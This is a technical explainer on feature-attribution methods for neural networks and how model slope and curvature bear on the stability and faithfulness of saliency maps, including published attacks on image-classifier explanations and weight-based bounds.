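# How a model's sensitivity to its input affects the quality of its explanations

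## What do sensitivity, stability and faithfulness mean?

Feature attribution is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It gives each feature of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or an entry in a patient's record, a score for its part in the prediction. For an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. People use attributions to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence and to look for faults in models too large to read parameter by parameter.

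Much of the research on attribution compares methods, but the same method can give steady scores for one model and erratic scores for another. This may depend partly on the model's *sensitivity*, which is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. Whether less sensitive models get better explanations depends on what "better" means. An explanation is *stable* if similar inputs receive similar attributions, and *faithful* if the attribution describes what the model's output depends on. An explanation can be either without the other, so each property needs its own measure.

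### Six attribution methods

We can treat a classifier as a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one number, the score of a chosen class. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes this score from just before the softmax, the last step, which turns the classifier's raw scores into probabilities. An attribution is a vector $\phi(x)$ with one entry per feature $x_i$.

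The simplest choice is the input gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, whose entries are the derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Each entry gives the rate at which the class score rises as that feature increases, at $x$ and nowhere else. SmoothGrad adds random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to the input many times over and averages the gradients, which gives an estimate of $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)]$. Integrated gradients needs a reference input $x'$, the baseline (an all-black image, say). It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies each entry by the distance travelled in that feature:

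$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

The entries add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ exactly, a property known as completeness.

Occlusion, SHAP and LIME need no derivatives. They mask or replace features and watch the output, and Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, place them in a larger class of removal-based explanations. Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a baseline value and records the drop in score. SHAP measures the same drop in the company of every possible subset $S$ of the other features and takes a weighted average:

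$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big],$$

where $x_S$ is the input with only the features in $S$ left in place. The weights come from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, and they amount to averaging over every order in which the features could arrive. The sum runs over so many subsets that exact computation is generally out of reach beyond about twenty features, and software estimates it from a sample. LIME draws masked copies of the input, queries the model on each, and fits a linear formula $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the answers, where $z_i$ is 1 if a copy keeps feature $i$ and 0 if not. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit. The coefficients are the attribution.

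Sarpong and Commey use a model small enough to check by hand, $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, to show how these definitions differ. They compute integrated gradients and the Shapley value, and the other rows below follow by substitution. The baseline is $(0, 0)$ wherever a method needs one.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
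| SmoothGrad | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| SHAP | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| LIME, all four masks with equal weight | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

None of these attributions is a mistake. Occlusion assigns each feature the whole product because removing either one destroys it, while SHAP splits the product between them because neither contributes anything alone. Moving the baseline to $(1, 0)$ changes the integrated gradients attribution to $(0, 1)$, even though the model and prediction stay the same. Methods also disagree considerably on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So researchers have no agreed correct attribution to compare the others against, and they grade attributions by their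 properties instead.

### How steep is the model, and how bent?

The gradient norm, $\|\nabla f(x)\|$, is the length of the input gradient. A small step $\delta$ from $x$ changes the score by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$, which is at most the gradient norm times the length of the step. For the product model at $(1,1)$, the gradient norm is $\sqrt{2}$.

The Lipschitz constant extends this from one point to a whole region. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

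$$L = \sup_{u \neq v} \frac{|f(u) - f(v)|}{\|u - v\|}.$$

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) explains that $L$ equals the largest gradient norm in the region if the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Along the line from $u$ to $v$, the score never changes faster than the largest gradient norm, so the total change is at most that norm times the distance. $L$ cannot be smaller, because a tiny step along the gradient at the steepest point gives a ratio of change to distance as close to that norm as one likes. Networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero) have kinks where no gradient exists. There, a generalised gradient, which covers all the slopes that meet at the kink, is used instead.

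When the region is the whole input space, $L$ is the global Lipschitz constant, which may not be finite. For example, the gradient of $x_1 x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1)$, whose length grows without limit as the inputs grow. On the unit square, the constant is $\sqrt{2}$. Luo notes that the dot-product self-attention in language models, which also multiplies together quantities computed from the input, has no finite global constant either. A local Lipschitz constant avoids this problem by considering only inputs within a set distance $r$ of a given $x$.

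Khan and colleagues use a third version, which they take from earlier work on verifying neural networks. A function is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $L$, radius $r$ and failure rate $\alpha$ if

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \;\big|\; \|x - x'\| \le r\,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha ,$$

with $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the data. In words: among pairs of inputs that lie close together, at least a share $1 - \alpha$ obey the bound. Setting $\alpha = 0$ brings back the ordinary definition at that radius. The attraction is practical, since one can estimate the share from a dataset, and a few freak pairs do not spoil the constant for everything else. The price is that the definition is silent about those freak pairs, which may be exactly the inputs an attacker would look for. (Khan and colleagues put the attribution in the place of the output in the same formula and get a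 stability score, explainer astuteness.)

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for large networks. Luo describes an integer-programming method that is exact for ReLU networks on a bounded region, but it takes too much computation for most models in use. People usually compute an upper bound instead. A layer with weight matrix $W$ stretches distances by at most its spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, the largest singular value of $W$, and a ReLU doesn't increase them. These factors multiply when layers are stacked, so the Lipschitz constant of the network is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

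That product is usually far too high. It would be exact only if the direction each layer stretches most came out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most, and nothing were lost at the activations in between. Luo cites an analysis by Virmaux and Scaman in which those directions are random and independent of one another. An estimate that accounts for the misalignment is then smaller by a factor of $\pi^{L-1}$ for $L$ layers, or about 30,000 for ten layers. Directions in trained networks are not independent, so this factor is not a valid correction for a real bound, but it gives an idea of how loose the product can be.

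One can estimate the Lipschitz constant from below by computing gradient norms at a sample of inputs and keeping the largest. This takes little compute but misses any steep point outside the sample. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of compressed language models, compared this sampled maximum with the average gradient norm on LLaMA-2-7B, using the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words. A handful of tokens with very large gradients sharply raised the maximum, while the gradients of nearly all other tokens stayed below 0.02. The average was much smaller but followed a similar trend, so it works as a rough gauge for comparing versions of a model, though, unlike the Lipschitz constant, it describes the typical input and not the worst one. When a researcher reports that a model has become smoother,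 it is worth checking whether the product of layer norms, the sampled maximum or the average fell, because a training method can lower one and leave the others almost unchanged.

All of these numbers concern slope. Curvature concerns how fast the slope changes. The second derivatives of $f$ form a matrix $H$, the Hessian, and for a small step

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \nabla f(x + \delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H\delta .$$

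The largest absolute eigenvalue of $H$ measures curvature and, by the second formula, limits how far the input gradient can move per unit of step. A steep model need not have high curvature. For example, $f(x) = 100\,x_1$ has a gradient norm of 100, but its curvature is zero because its input gradient is the same at every input. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists, and its gradient changes only at the kinks, where it jumps.

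### Measures of stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, applied the Lipschitz idea to the explanation itself. Their score for an input $x$ is the largest ratio

$$\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}$$

over all $y$ within a small distance of $x$. They chose a local score on purpose, because nobody expects a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a lorry to have the same explanation. Finding the worst $y$ is a search problem, and an awkward one for methods such as LIME, where each trial means computing a fresh explanation: they allowed 200 trials per input for most methods and only 40 for LIME and SHAP. For data in categories, where a tiny change to an input makes no sense, they took the maximum over nearby members of the test set instead. They also said that no single value of the ratio is the right one. It serves to compare one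 method with another.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution within a radius $r$:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\| .$$

In a ReLU network, the ratio of gradient change to input change has no upper limit near a kink, because an arbitrarily short step across the kink changes the input gradient by a fixed amount. Max-sensitivity measures only the size of that jump. It is also easy to estimate by sampling random points in the ball, although sampling can only underestimate the maximum. For $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, moving the input by some distance moves the gradient by the same distance, so the ratio is 1 everywhere and max-sensitivity equals the ball's radius $r$.

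Both scores depend on the scale of the attributions, which is important when comparing models. Dividing all of a classifier's class scores by two leaves the predicted class unchanged for every input, but it halves the Lipschitz constant, every attribution in the table above, the stability ratio and max-sensitivity. The model then appears less sensitive and its explanations more stable, although only the scale has changed. Some of any link between sensitivity and stability could therefore come from differences in scale, unless the experimenter first brings attributions to a common length or compares only their rankings. Relative stability scores, which use percentage changes, are one attempt to deal with this.

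Yeh and colleagues themselves point out a more basic limit. An attribution that returns the same vector for every input is perfectly stable, so it has the best possible max-sensitivity, but it contains no information about the model.

### Measures of faithfulness

Infidelity, also from Yeh and colleagues, tests an attribution as a prediction. Subtract a perturbation $I$ from the input. If the attribution is right, the sum of each feature's score times the change in that feature should match the change in the output. Infidelity is the mean squared error of that prediction:

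$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

A lower score is better. The evaluator has to choose the distribution of $I$, and that choice can determine which method scores better. In the product model at $(1,1)$, the output falls by 1 whether $I$ removes both features or only $x_1$. If $I$ removes both, integrated gradients predicts the drop exactly, while the input gradient predicts 2, a squared error of 1. If $I$ removes only $x_1$, the input gradient is exact, while integrated gradients predicts 1/2, a squared error of 1/4.

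Yeh and colleagues show that this is a general pattern. Infinitely small changes to single features make the input gradient the optimal explanation. Setting single features to zero makes occlusion optimal, up to a rescaling by the input, and a suitable distribution over subsets does the same for the Shapley value. This unifies the field, as they say. It also means that an infidelity score is close to meaningless unless the perturbation is reported with it, and that two models must be compared using the same perturbation.

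Removal tests use only the ranking of the features. The tester deletes the features with the highest attributions, a few per cent at a time, and records how quickly the class score or the accuracy falls. The fall is steep if the attribution has found what the model depends on. Samek and colleagues proposed an early version of this test. A photograph with holes in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture looks strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. SHAP, LIME and occlusion have the same problem when they compute their attributions. If two features always agree in the data, the masked input $(1, 0)$ never occurs in practice, and the model's output there is unreliable.

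Hooker and colleagues answered the objection with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which trains a new model on the images with the pixels removed. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the attribution's score depends on what a different model can still learn. ROAD ("remove and debias") avoids retraining by filling each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the gap is hard to notice and its outline does not reveal the class.

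A faithful attribution need not be stable. *ExSum* (2022), a paper on how people draw general conclusions from individual explanations, gives the example of a decision tree that first checks whether the second feature is above or below a threshold of about 3. Two inputs that differ only in having 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. If it does, correct explanations of the two predictions should differ. This conflict between faithfulness and stability arises only for pairs of inputs on either side of a split, and how often it arises depends on how many splits the model has near the data.

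Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is the property of looking right to a person. A saliency map that neatly outlines a bird is plausible, but if the classifier in fact relied on the caption under the picture, the map is unfaithful, and its plausibility makes it more misleading. Yeh and colleagues tested such a case. They trained one classifier that relied on pictures of birds and frogs and another that relied on the captions beside them, then asked 16 people to judge from the explanations which half of the image a model was using. People were right 47% of the time with the input gradient, 50% with SmoothGrad and 53% with integrated gradients, all close to chance. With an attribution optimised for low infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. The design is good because it asks people what the model used, not which explanation they prefer. However, the comparison favours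 the optimised attribution, because infidelity was defined here by removing one half of the image, and people had to choose between the same two halves.

### One word, three uses

"Sensitivity" has several meanings in this literature. Here it always means how much the model's output changes with the input. Yeh and colleagues apply the word to the explanation instead, so a paper that follows them can report "low sensitivity" for a method without having measured the model's slope. "Sensitivity" is also the name of an axiom that attribution methods should satisfy, which Sarpong and Commey state in two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in just one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. A feature on which the function does not depend must get a score of zero. "Lipschitz" is also used in two ways, for a constant of the model by Khan and colleagues and for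 a constant of the explanation by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola.

A one-feature model shows how much the three uses of "sensitivity" can differ. Let $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, a score that rises with $x$ and levels off at 1, and explain the input $x = 2$ against a baseline of 0. The model is flat around 2, so its local sensitivity there is zero. The input gradient is zero throughout the neighbourhood, so its max-sensitivity is also zero, the best possible score. But the gradient fails the sensitivity axiom, because the output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, yet the only feature gets a score of zero. Sarpong and Commey mention raw gradients as a method that can satisfy this axiom, but the gradient does not satisfy it on this function. Integrated gradients gives the feature a score of 1.

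## Why can a gradient explanation change when the prediction does not?

A steep model can have the same gradient explanation at every input, as the linear model $f(x) = 100\,x_1$ does. The function $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, but its gradient explanation can change abruptly. If $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number, the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the input $(1 + \varepsilon, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(1, 1 + \varepsilon)$. The output is $1 + \varepsilon$ at both inputs, so a tiny change in the input shifts all the attribution from $x_1$ to $x_2$ without changing the prediction.

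The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how much the gradient can change. No gradient is longer than $L$, so two gradients differ by at most $2L$. The function $f(x) = |x|$ reaches this limit, since its gradient is $-1$ to the left of zero and $+1$ to the right. But the limit is $2L$ however close the two inputs are, so it doesn't guarantee that nearby inputs have similar gradients, which is what stability requires.

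### The curvature bound

The change in the gradient depends on curvature. Walk in a straight line from $x$ to $y$. At each point the gradient changes at a rate given by the Hessian $H$ times the direction of travel, and adding up these changes gives

$$\nabla f(y) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H\big(x + t(y - x)\big)\,(y - x)\, dt .$$

The Hessian stretches a vector by at most its largest absolute eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue never exceeds $K$ along the line, then

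$$\|\nabla f(y) - \nabla f(x)\| \le K\,\|y - x\| .$$

Max-sensitivity within a radius $r$ is therefore at most $Kr$ for the gradient explanation, as Yeh and colleagues also derive. This bound does not depend on the model's slope. For the linear model, $K = 0$. No finite $K$ exists for the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, because its gradient jumps where $x_1 = x_2$.

Rounding off the corner gives a version with finite curvature:

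$$f_b(x) = \frac{1}{b} \log\!\big(e^{b x_1} + e^{b x_2}\big).$$

The number $b$ sets how sharp the corner is, and $f_b$ approaches the true maximum as $b$ grows. The gradient is $(p,\, 1 - p)$ with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-b(x_1 - x_2)})$, and differentiating once more gives

$$H = b\,p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $0$ and $2b\,p(1-p)$. Curvature peaks at a tie, where $p = 1/2$ and the larger eigenvalue is $b/2$. The table below applies the bound to the pair of inputs from the opening example, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. They lie about 0.014 apart.

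| $b$ | Gradient at (1.01, 1) | Change in gradient | Curvature bound | Largest gap between $f_b$ and the true maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.69 |
| 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000 | (1.000, 0.000) | 1.41 | 7.1 | 0.0007 |

All four models have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The bound is almost exact when the step is short compared with the width of the rounded corner. In the last row the bound is far too high, and the ceiling of $2L = 2$ is tighter. At $b = 10$ the model never differs from the true maximum by more than 0.07, yet its explanation moves only a twentieth as far as the true maximum's.

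The example also shows why the prediction can stay the same when the explanation changes. At a tie, the gradient of $f_b$ is $(1/2, 1/2)$, so the output changes fastest when both features rise together. The explanation changes fastest when one feature rises as the other falls, along $(1, -1)$, the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue. These directions are perpendicular, so the step that changes the explanation most leaves the output unchanged to first order. Images have thousands of pixels, so there are thousands of directions perpendicular to the gradient, and the explanation is stable only if curvature is low in all of them.

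People often look only at the relative sizes of the scores in a saliency map, and for a given curvature, these change less when the model is steeper. For a small step, the angle by which the gradient turns is at most roughly the curvature times the distance, divided by the gradient norm. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = 100\,x_3 + \max(x_1, x_2)$ jumps from $(1, 0, 100)$ to $(0, 1, 100)$ at the tie $x_1 = x_2$. The jump has length $\sqrt{2}$, the same as for the maximum alone, but the gradient turns by only 0.8 degrees instead of 90.

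### An attack on the saliency map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that real image classifiers have directions like this and that an attacker can find them. They rescaled every attribution to sum to 1, so that only relative scores count. Their attacker looks for the perturbation that changes the attribution most without moving any pixel value by more than a fixed amount or changing the predicted class.

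The search takes 300 small steps. Each step raises or lowers every pixel, whichever makes the new attribution less like the old one. The attacker then keeps the image whose attribution changed most, among those that still have the original label. Three versions of the attack define this change differently. One lowers the scores of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a targeted attack draws the scores into a region the attacker chooses.

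The search needs second derivatives, which in a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, during the search only. The images they found also worked against the original ReLU network.

They ran the attacks on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, using SqueezeNet, a small pretrained classifier. When they randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, evidently on the usual scale of 0 to 255, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes score differences back through the network from a reference input. The top-$k$ and centre-of-mass attacks changed the explanations far more than random noise of the same size, while the classifier's confidence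 hardly changed. In one photograph of a lorry, the targeted attack moved the hot spot to a cloud above the lorry. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

The 30% figure overstates how much the noise visibly changed the maps. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise disturbed only local patches and left the maps' overall shape largely intact. The displacement of the centre of mass tracked visible change better than the overlap of top pixels did. The deliberate attacks are stronger evidence of fragility because they moved the whole map.

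Their explanation for the attacks' success combines curvature with the number of features. Take a model $S(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, a weighted sum passed through a curved function $g$. A small step $\delta$ changes each feature's score by the relative amount

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\; g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)} .$$

If the attacker moves each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For a $w$ of length 1 spread evenly over $d$ features, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$. This is about 55 for the 3,072 values of an image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and about 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Images from CIFAR-10 were harder to attack than those from ImageNet, which fits the argument, although the two experiments used different networks as well as different image sizes.

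This model is a poor illustration, though, because its gradient, $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$, is a multiple of $w$ at every input. All the attribution scores grow or shrink by the same proportion, so the attribution doesn't change once it is rescaled to sum to 1. A model needs at least two components pointing in different directions before the shares can shift, as they do in the maximum. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues show that for one such model, a network with one hidden layer, the step that changes the explanation most is generally not the step that changes the output score most. They also plotted the angle between these two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and present the directions as orthogonal. This is partly expected, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

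### Walking along a contour

In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) describe the same weakness geometrically. With two features, the inputs that share an output form a contour line, as on a map, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to the contour. Moving along a contour keeps the output constant, but if the contour bends, the gradient changes direction. In 2019, the same four researchers and two others had shown that an attacker can do more than scramble a saliency map. An imperceptible perturbation can make the saliency map reproduce a picture the attacker chooses while all the class scores, not only the winning label, stay approximately the same.

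One of their examples is a network with two ReLU units,

$$g(x) = \mathrm{relu}\!\left(\tfrac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \mathrm{relu}\!\left(\tfrac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The contour $g = 1$ consists of three straight pieces. Between $(0, -\sqrt{2})$ and $(0, \sqrt{2})$, the gradient is $(0.71, -0.71)$ on the lowest piece, $(1.41, 0)$ on the middle one and $(0.71, 0.71)$ on the highest. The gradient changes only at the two corners, where a unit switches on or off.

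Softplus rounds these corners. Its formula is $\frac{1}{b}\log(1 + e^{bz})$, its second derivative is at most $b/4$, and it approaches ReLU as $b$ goes to infinity. The maximum can be written as $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, and replacing this ReLU with softplus gives the smoothed maximum $f_b$. In 2019 the group replaced ReLU with softplus only when computing explanations. Like SmoothGrad, this smooths the explanation and leaves the trained model unchanged. In 2020 they trained networks with softplus from the start.

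They trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different values of $b$, added random noise to all 10,000 test images, and correlated each image's saliency maps with and without the noise. The results below are for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range.

| Activation | Test accuracy | Weight norm | Hessian norm | Correlation of maps |
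| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 85.8% | 30.8 | undefined | 0.32 |
| Softplus, $b = 10$ | 85.6% | 30.0 | 504 | 0.34 |
| Softplus, $b = 5$ | 85.6% | 28.7 | 281 | 0.39 |
| Softplus, $b = 1$ | 85.6% | 27.8 | 59 | 0.61 |
| Softplus, $b = 0.5$ | 84.5% | 28.8 | 39 | 0.67 |

As $b$ decreased from 10 to 0.5, the Hessian norm fell by a factor of 13, the correlation nearly doubled, and accuracy dropped by about one point. Correlation ignores the scale of the scores, so uniformly shrinking a model's outputs would not raise it. Constant weight norms don't guarantee a constant slope, but they make it harder to attribute the improvement to a general shrinking of the network. Penalizing the Hessian directly during training raised the correlation further. The noise was random, however, so the table shows typical stability, while the curvature bound concerns the worst case.

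The value of $b$ alone also does not determine how smooth a network is. A network with $b = 10$ computes the same function as one with $b = 1$ whose first-layer weights are ten times larger and last-layer weights ten times smaller, once the biases are adjusted. Training could in principle undo the smoothing by rescaling the weights, but Dombrowski and colleagues checked them layer by layer and found that it did not.

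### Bounds from the weights

The curvature bound needs $K$, the largest curvature anywhere on the path, and finding it exactly for a deep network is impractical. A formula that uses only the weights would be much cheaper. Yeh and colleagues propose one in an appendix, for an $l$-layer softplus network with $b = 1$ and no biases:

$$K \le \prod_{i=1}^{l} \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{4} .$$

In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues give a bound for general activations that is a product of the same form. They call it suggestive but not conclusive because such bounds are rarely tight.

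Looseness is not the problem with this formula, because it can also be too low. Take one input feature and two layers, each with weight 1, so that $f(x) = \sigma(\sigma(x))$ with $\sigma(v) = \log(1 + e^v)$. The formula allows a curvature of at most $1/16$. The chain rule gives

$$f''(x) = \sigma''(\sigma(x))\,\sigma'(x)^2 + \sigma'(\sigma(x))\,\sigma''(x) .$$

At $x = 0$ the inner layer has $\sigma = \log 2$, $\sigma' = 1/2$ and $\sigma'' = 1/4$, and the outer layer, evaluated at $\log 2$, has $\sigma' = 2/3$ and $\sigma'' = 2/9$. So

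$$f''(0) = \tfrac{2}{9} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{2}{9},$$

which is more than three times the supposed maximum. The product is not a valid bound for networks with more than one layer.

In a footnote to their derivation, Ghorbani and colleagues mistakenly take the Lipschitz constant of a product of two functions to be the product of their Lipschitz constants. The function $x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so by this rule $x^2$ would too, but $x^2$ has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line. The gradient of a layered network is a product with one factor per layer, so by the product rule its derivative is a sum with one term per layer.

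Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound that has this form. For softplus it reads

$$\|H\|_F \le \frac{b}{4} \sum_{m=1}^{l} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} \|W_i\|_F^2 \prod_{i=m+1}^{l} \|W_i\|_F \right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is never smaller than the largest absolute eigenvalue, so the formula also bounds $K$. Term $m$ covers the curvature that arises in layer $m$. The weights up to that layer appear squared because a second derivative involves two changes to the input, and both have to pass through those layers. The layers above pass the result on only once. For the two-layer example the sum comes to $1/2$, safely above $2/9$.

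The two formulas differ most in how they depend on depth. For ten layers with weight norms of 1 and $b = 1$, the product is about one millionth and the sum is 2.5. The product therefore wrongly implies that adding layers makes explanations steadier with no drawback. Both formulas still support the practical advice to keep the weights small, because every term of the sum grows with the weight norms.

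An experiment also supports that advice. In Dombrowski and colleagues' ReLU networks, raising the weight-decay setting from 0 to 0.005 cut the weight norm from 30.8 to 4.8 and raised the correlation between maps from 0.32 to 0.62, while accuracy stayed at 86%. But the product of the layers' norms also bounds the Lipschitz constant. Weight decay therefore lowers the bounds on both slope and curvature, and we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered.

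As $b$ goes to infinity the softplus bound becomes infinite, so ReLU networks need a separate argument. Dombrowski and colleagues treat the second derivative of ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike at zero. The spike has a finite integral, which is the jump in slope at the kink. For a path along which the output stays constant, they conclude that

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\|^2 \le n \prod_{i=1}^{l} \|W_i\|_F^2 ,$$

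where $n$ is the number of kinks the path crosses. With no kinks the explanation cannot change, which is right.

The theorem gives a weak numerical bound. The gradient of a ReLU network is never longer than the product of the weight norms, $P$, so any two gradients differ by at most $2P$. The theorem's bound, $\sqrt{n}\,P$, exceeds $2P$ when the path crosses more than four kinks. A classifier with many thousands of units can easily have more than four kinks within an imperceptible distance of a photograph. The stability of its explanations then depends on where the kinks lie and how much the gradient changes at each, and weight norms contain little information about either.

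### A bound for one input

A bound built from the weights has to hold for the worst input. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, instead bound how much the attribution of one image $x$ can change. For any perturbation of length at most $r$ that leaves the predicted class unchanged, their bound is $\xi r$, where $\xi$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of the attribution's derivatives at $x$. When the attribution is the input gradient, this matrix is the Hessian and $\xi$ is the curvature at $x$. The result is the curvature bound with the curvature at the starting point in place of the maximum along the path. This makes it computable, but the bound is guaranteed only if the attribution is linear in the perturbation, which for the input gradient means that the Hessian is constant throughout the neighbourhood.

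Under the linear approximation, the perturbation that most damages the explanation points along the leading singular vector, and the opposite perturbation does equal damage. The perturbations that keep the runner-up class from overtaking the predicted class fill one side of a flat boundary, the side that contains the original image. At least one of the two opposite perturbations must lie on that side. So if the runner-up is the only rival that matters, an attacker can do the same damage to the explanation without changing the prediction.

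Wang and Kong also work out the derivative matrix for integrated gradients, which depends on slope as well as curvature. One part of the matrix contains second derivatives, and the other is the average gradient along the path from the baseline. For $f(x) = 100\,x_1$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of $100\,x_1$, which changes a hundred times as fast as the input. So the rule that only curvature matters holds for the raw gradient but not for methods that multiply the gradient by the input. Dividing the bound on the change in an attribution by the length of the original attribution limits the angle through which it can turn.

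If the limit applies to each pixel separately rather than to the total length of the perturbation, finding the exact maximum is NP-hard. A crude conversion multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. Wang and Kong derive another bound from the sum of the absolute entries of $HH^\top$, where $H$ is now the derivative matrix of the attribution in use. This bound is tighter when most of the weight of $HH^\top$ lies on its diagonal, as they found for integrated gradients.

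They compared the bounds with more than 10 million attacks on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they used up to six models trained to resist attacks on predictions or on attributions. One of these models was trained partly with a method they had developed earlier. The table gives the range over the six models for integrated gradients. A ratio of 1 would mean the average attack reached the average bound.

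| Dataset | Average bound ÷ average change, limit on total length | Share of attacks that exceeded that bound | Average bound ÷ average change, limit per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 2.2 to 5.7 | 1.3% to 6.2% | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.1 to 1.6 | 0% to 6.2% | 2.8 to 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1 to 10.6 | 0% to 0.4% | 1.9 to 2.4 |

These bounds are tight by neural-network standards, and the true gap between bound and worst case may be smaller than measured, because an attack gives only a lower limit on the worst case. Wang and Kong tested the bound on total length with projected gradient descent, a standard attack on predictions. An attack aimed at the attribution might have changed it more, so some of the large ratios on CIFAR-10 may reflect a weak attack rather than a loose bound. The per-pixel tests used Ghorbani and colleagues' attack, which does target the attribution,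 and no attack exceeded the bound. Wang and Kong also report the smallest gap between bound and attack for each model, which was sometimes as little as 0.0001, but that describes only the closest image.

The attacks that exceeded the bound on total length show that the linear approximation sometimes fails. Wang and Kong measured its error for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 and found it was between 0.07 and 0.09, which they call negligible compared with an average attribution length of 3.47. The change in the attribution seems a fairer comparison, since that is what they are trying to bound. It averaged between 0.2 and 0.4 in the per-pixel tests on CIFAR-10, so the error is not negligible if the perturbations were of similar size.

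Their remedy is to move the image the full distance along the leading singular vector, measure how far the attribution changes, and scale up the bound if the change is larger than predicted. No attack exceeded the scaled bound. However, the scaling relies on a single trial point, which can fail for the smoothed maximum. With $b = 1{,}000$, the curvature at $(1.01, 1)$ is only 0.09, but it is 500 at the tie, 0.007 away. For a step of 0.014, the unscaled bound is 0.0013, but the gradient can change by 1.41. The test detects this change only if the trial point lies across the tie, and because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, the point may lie in the opposite direction.

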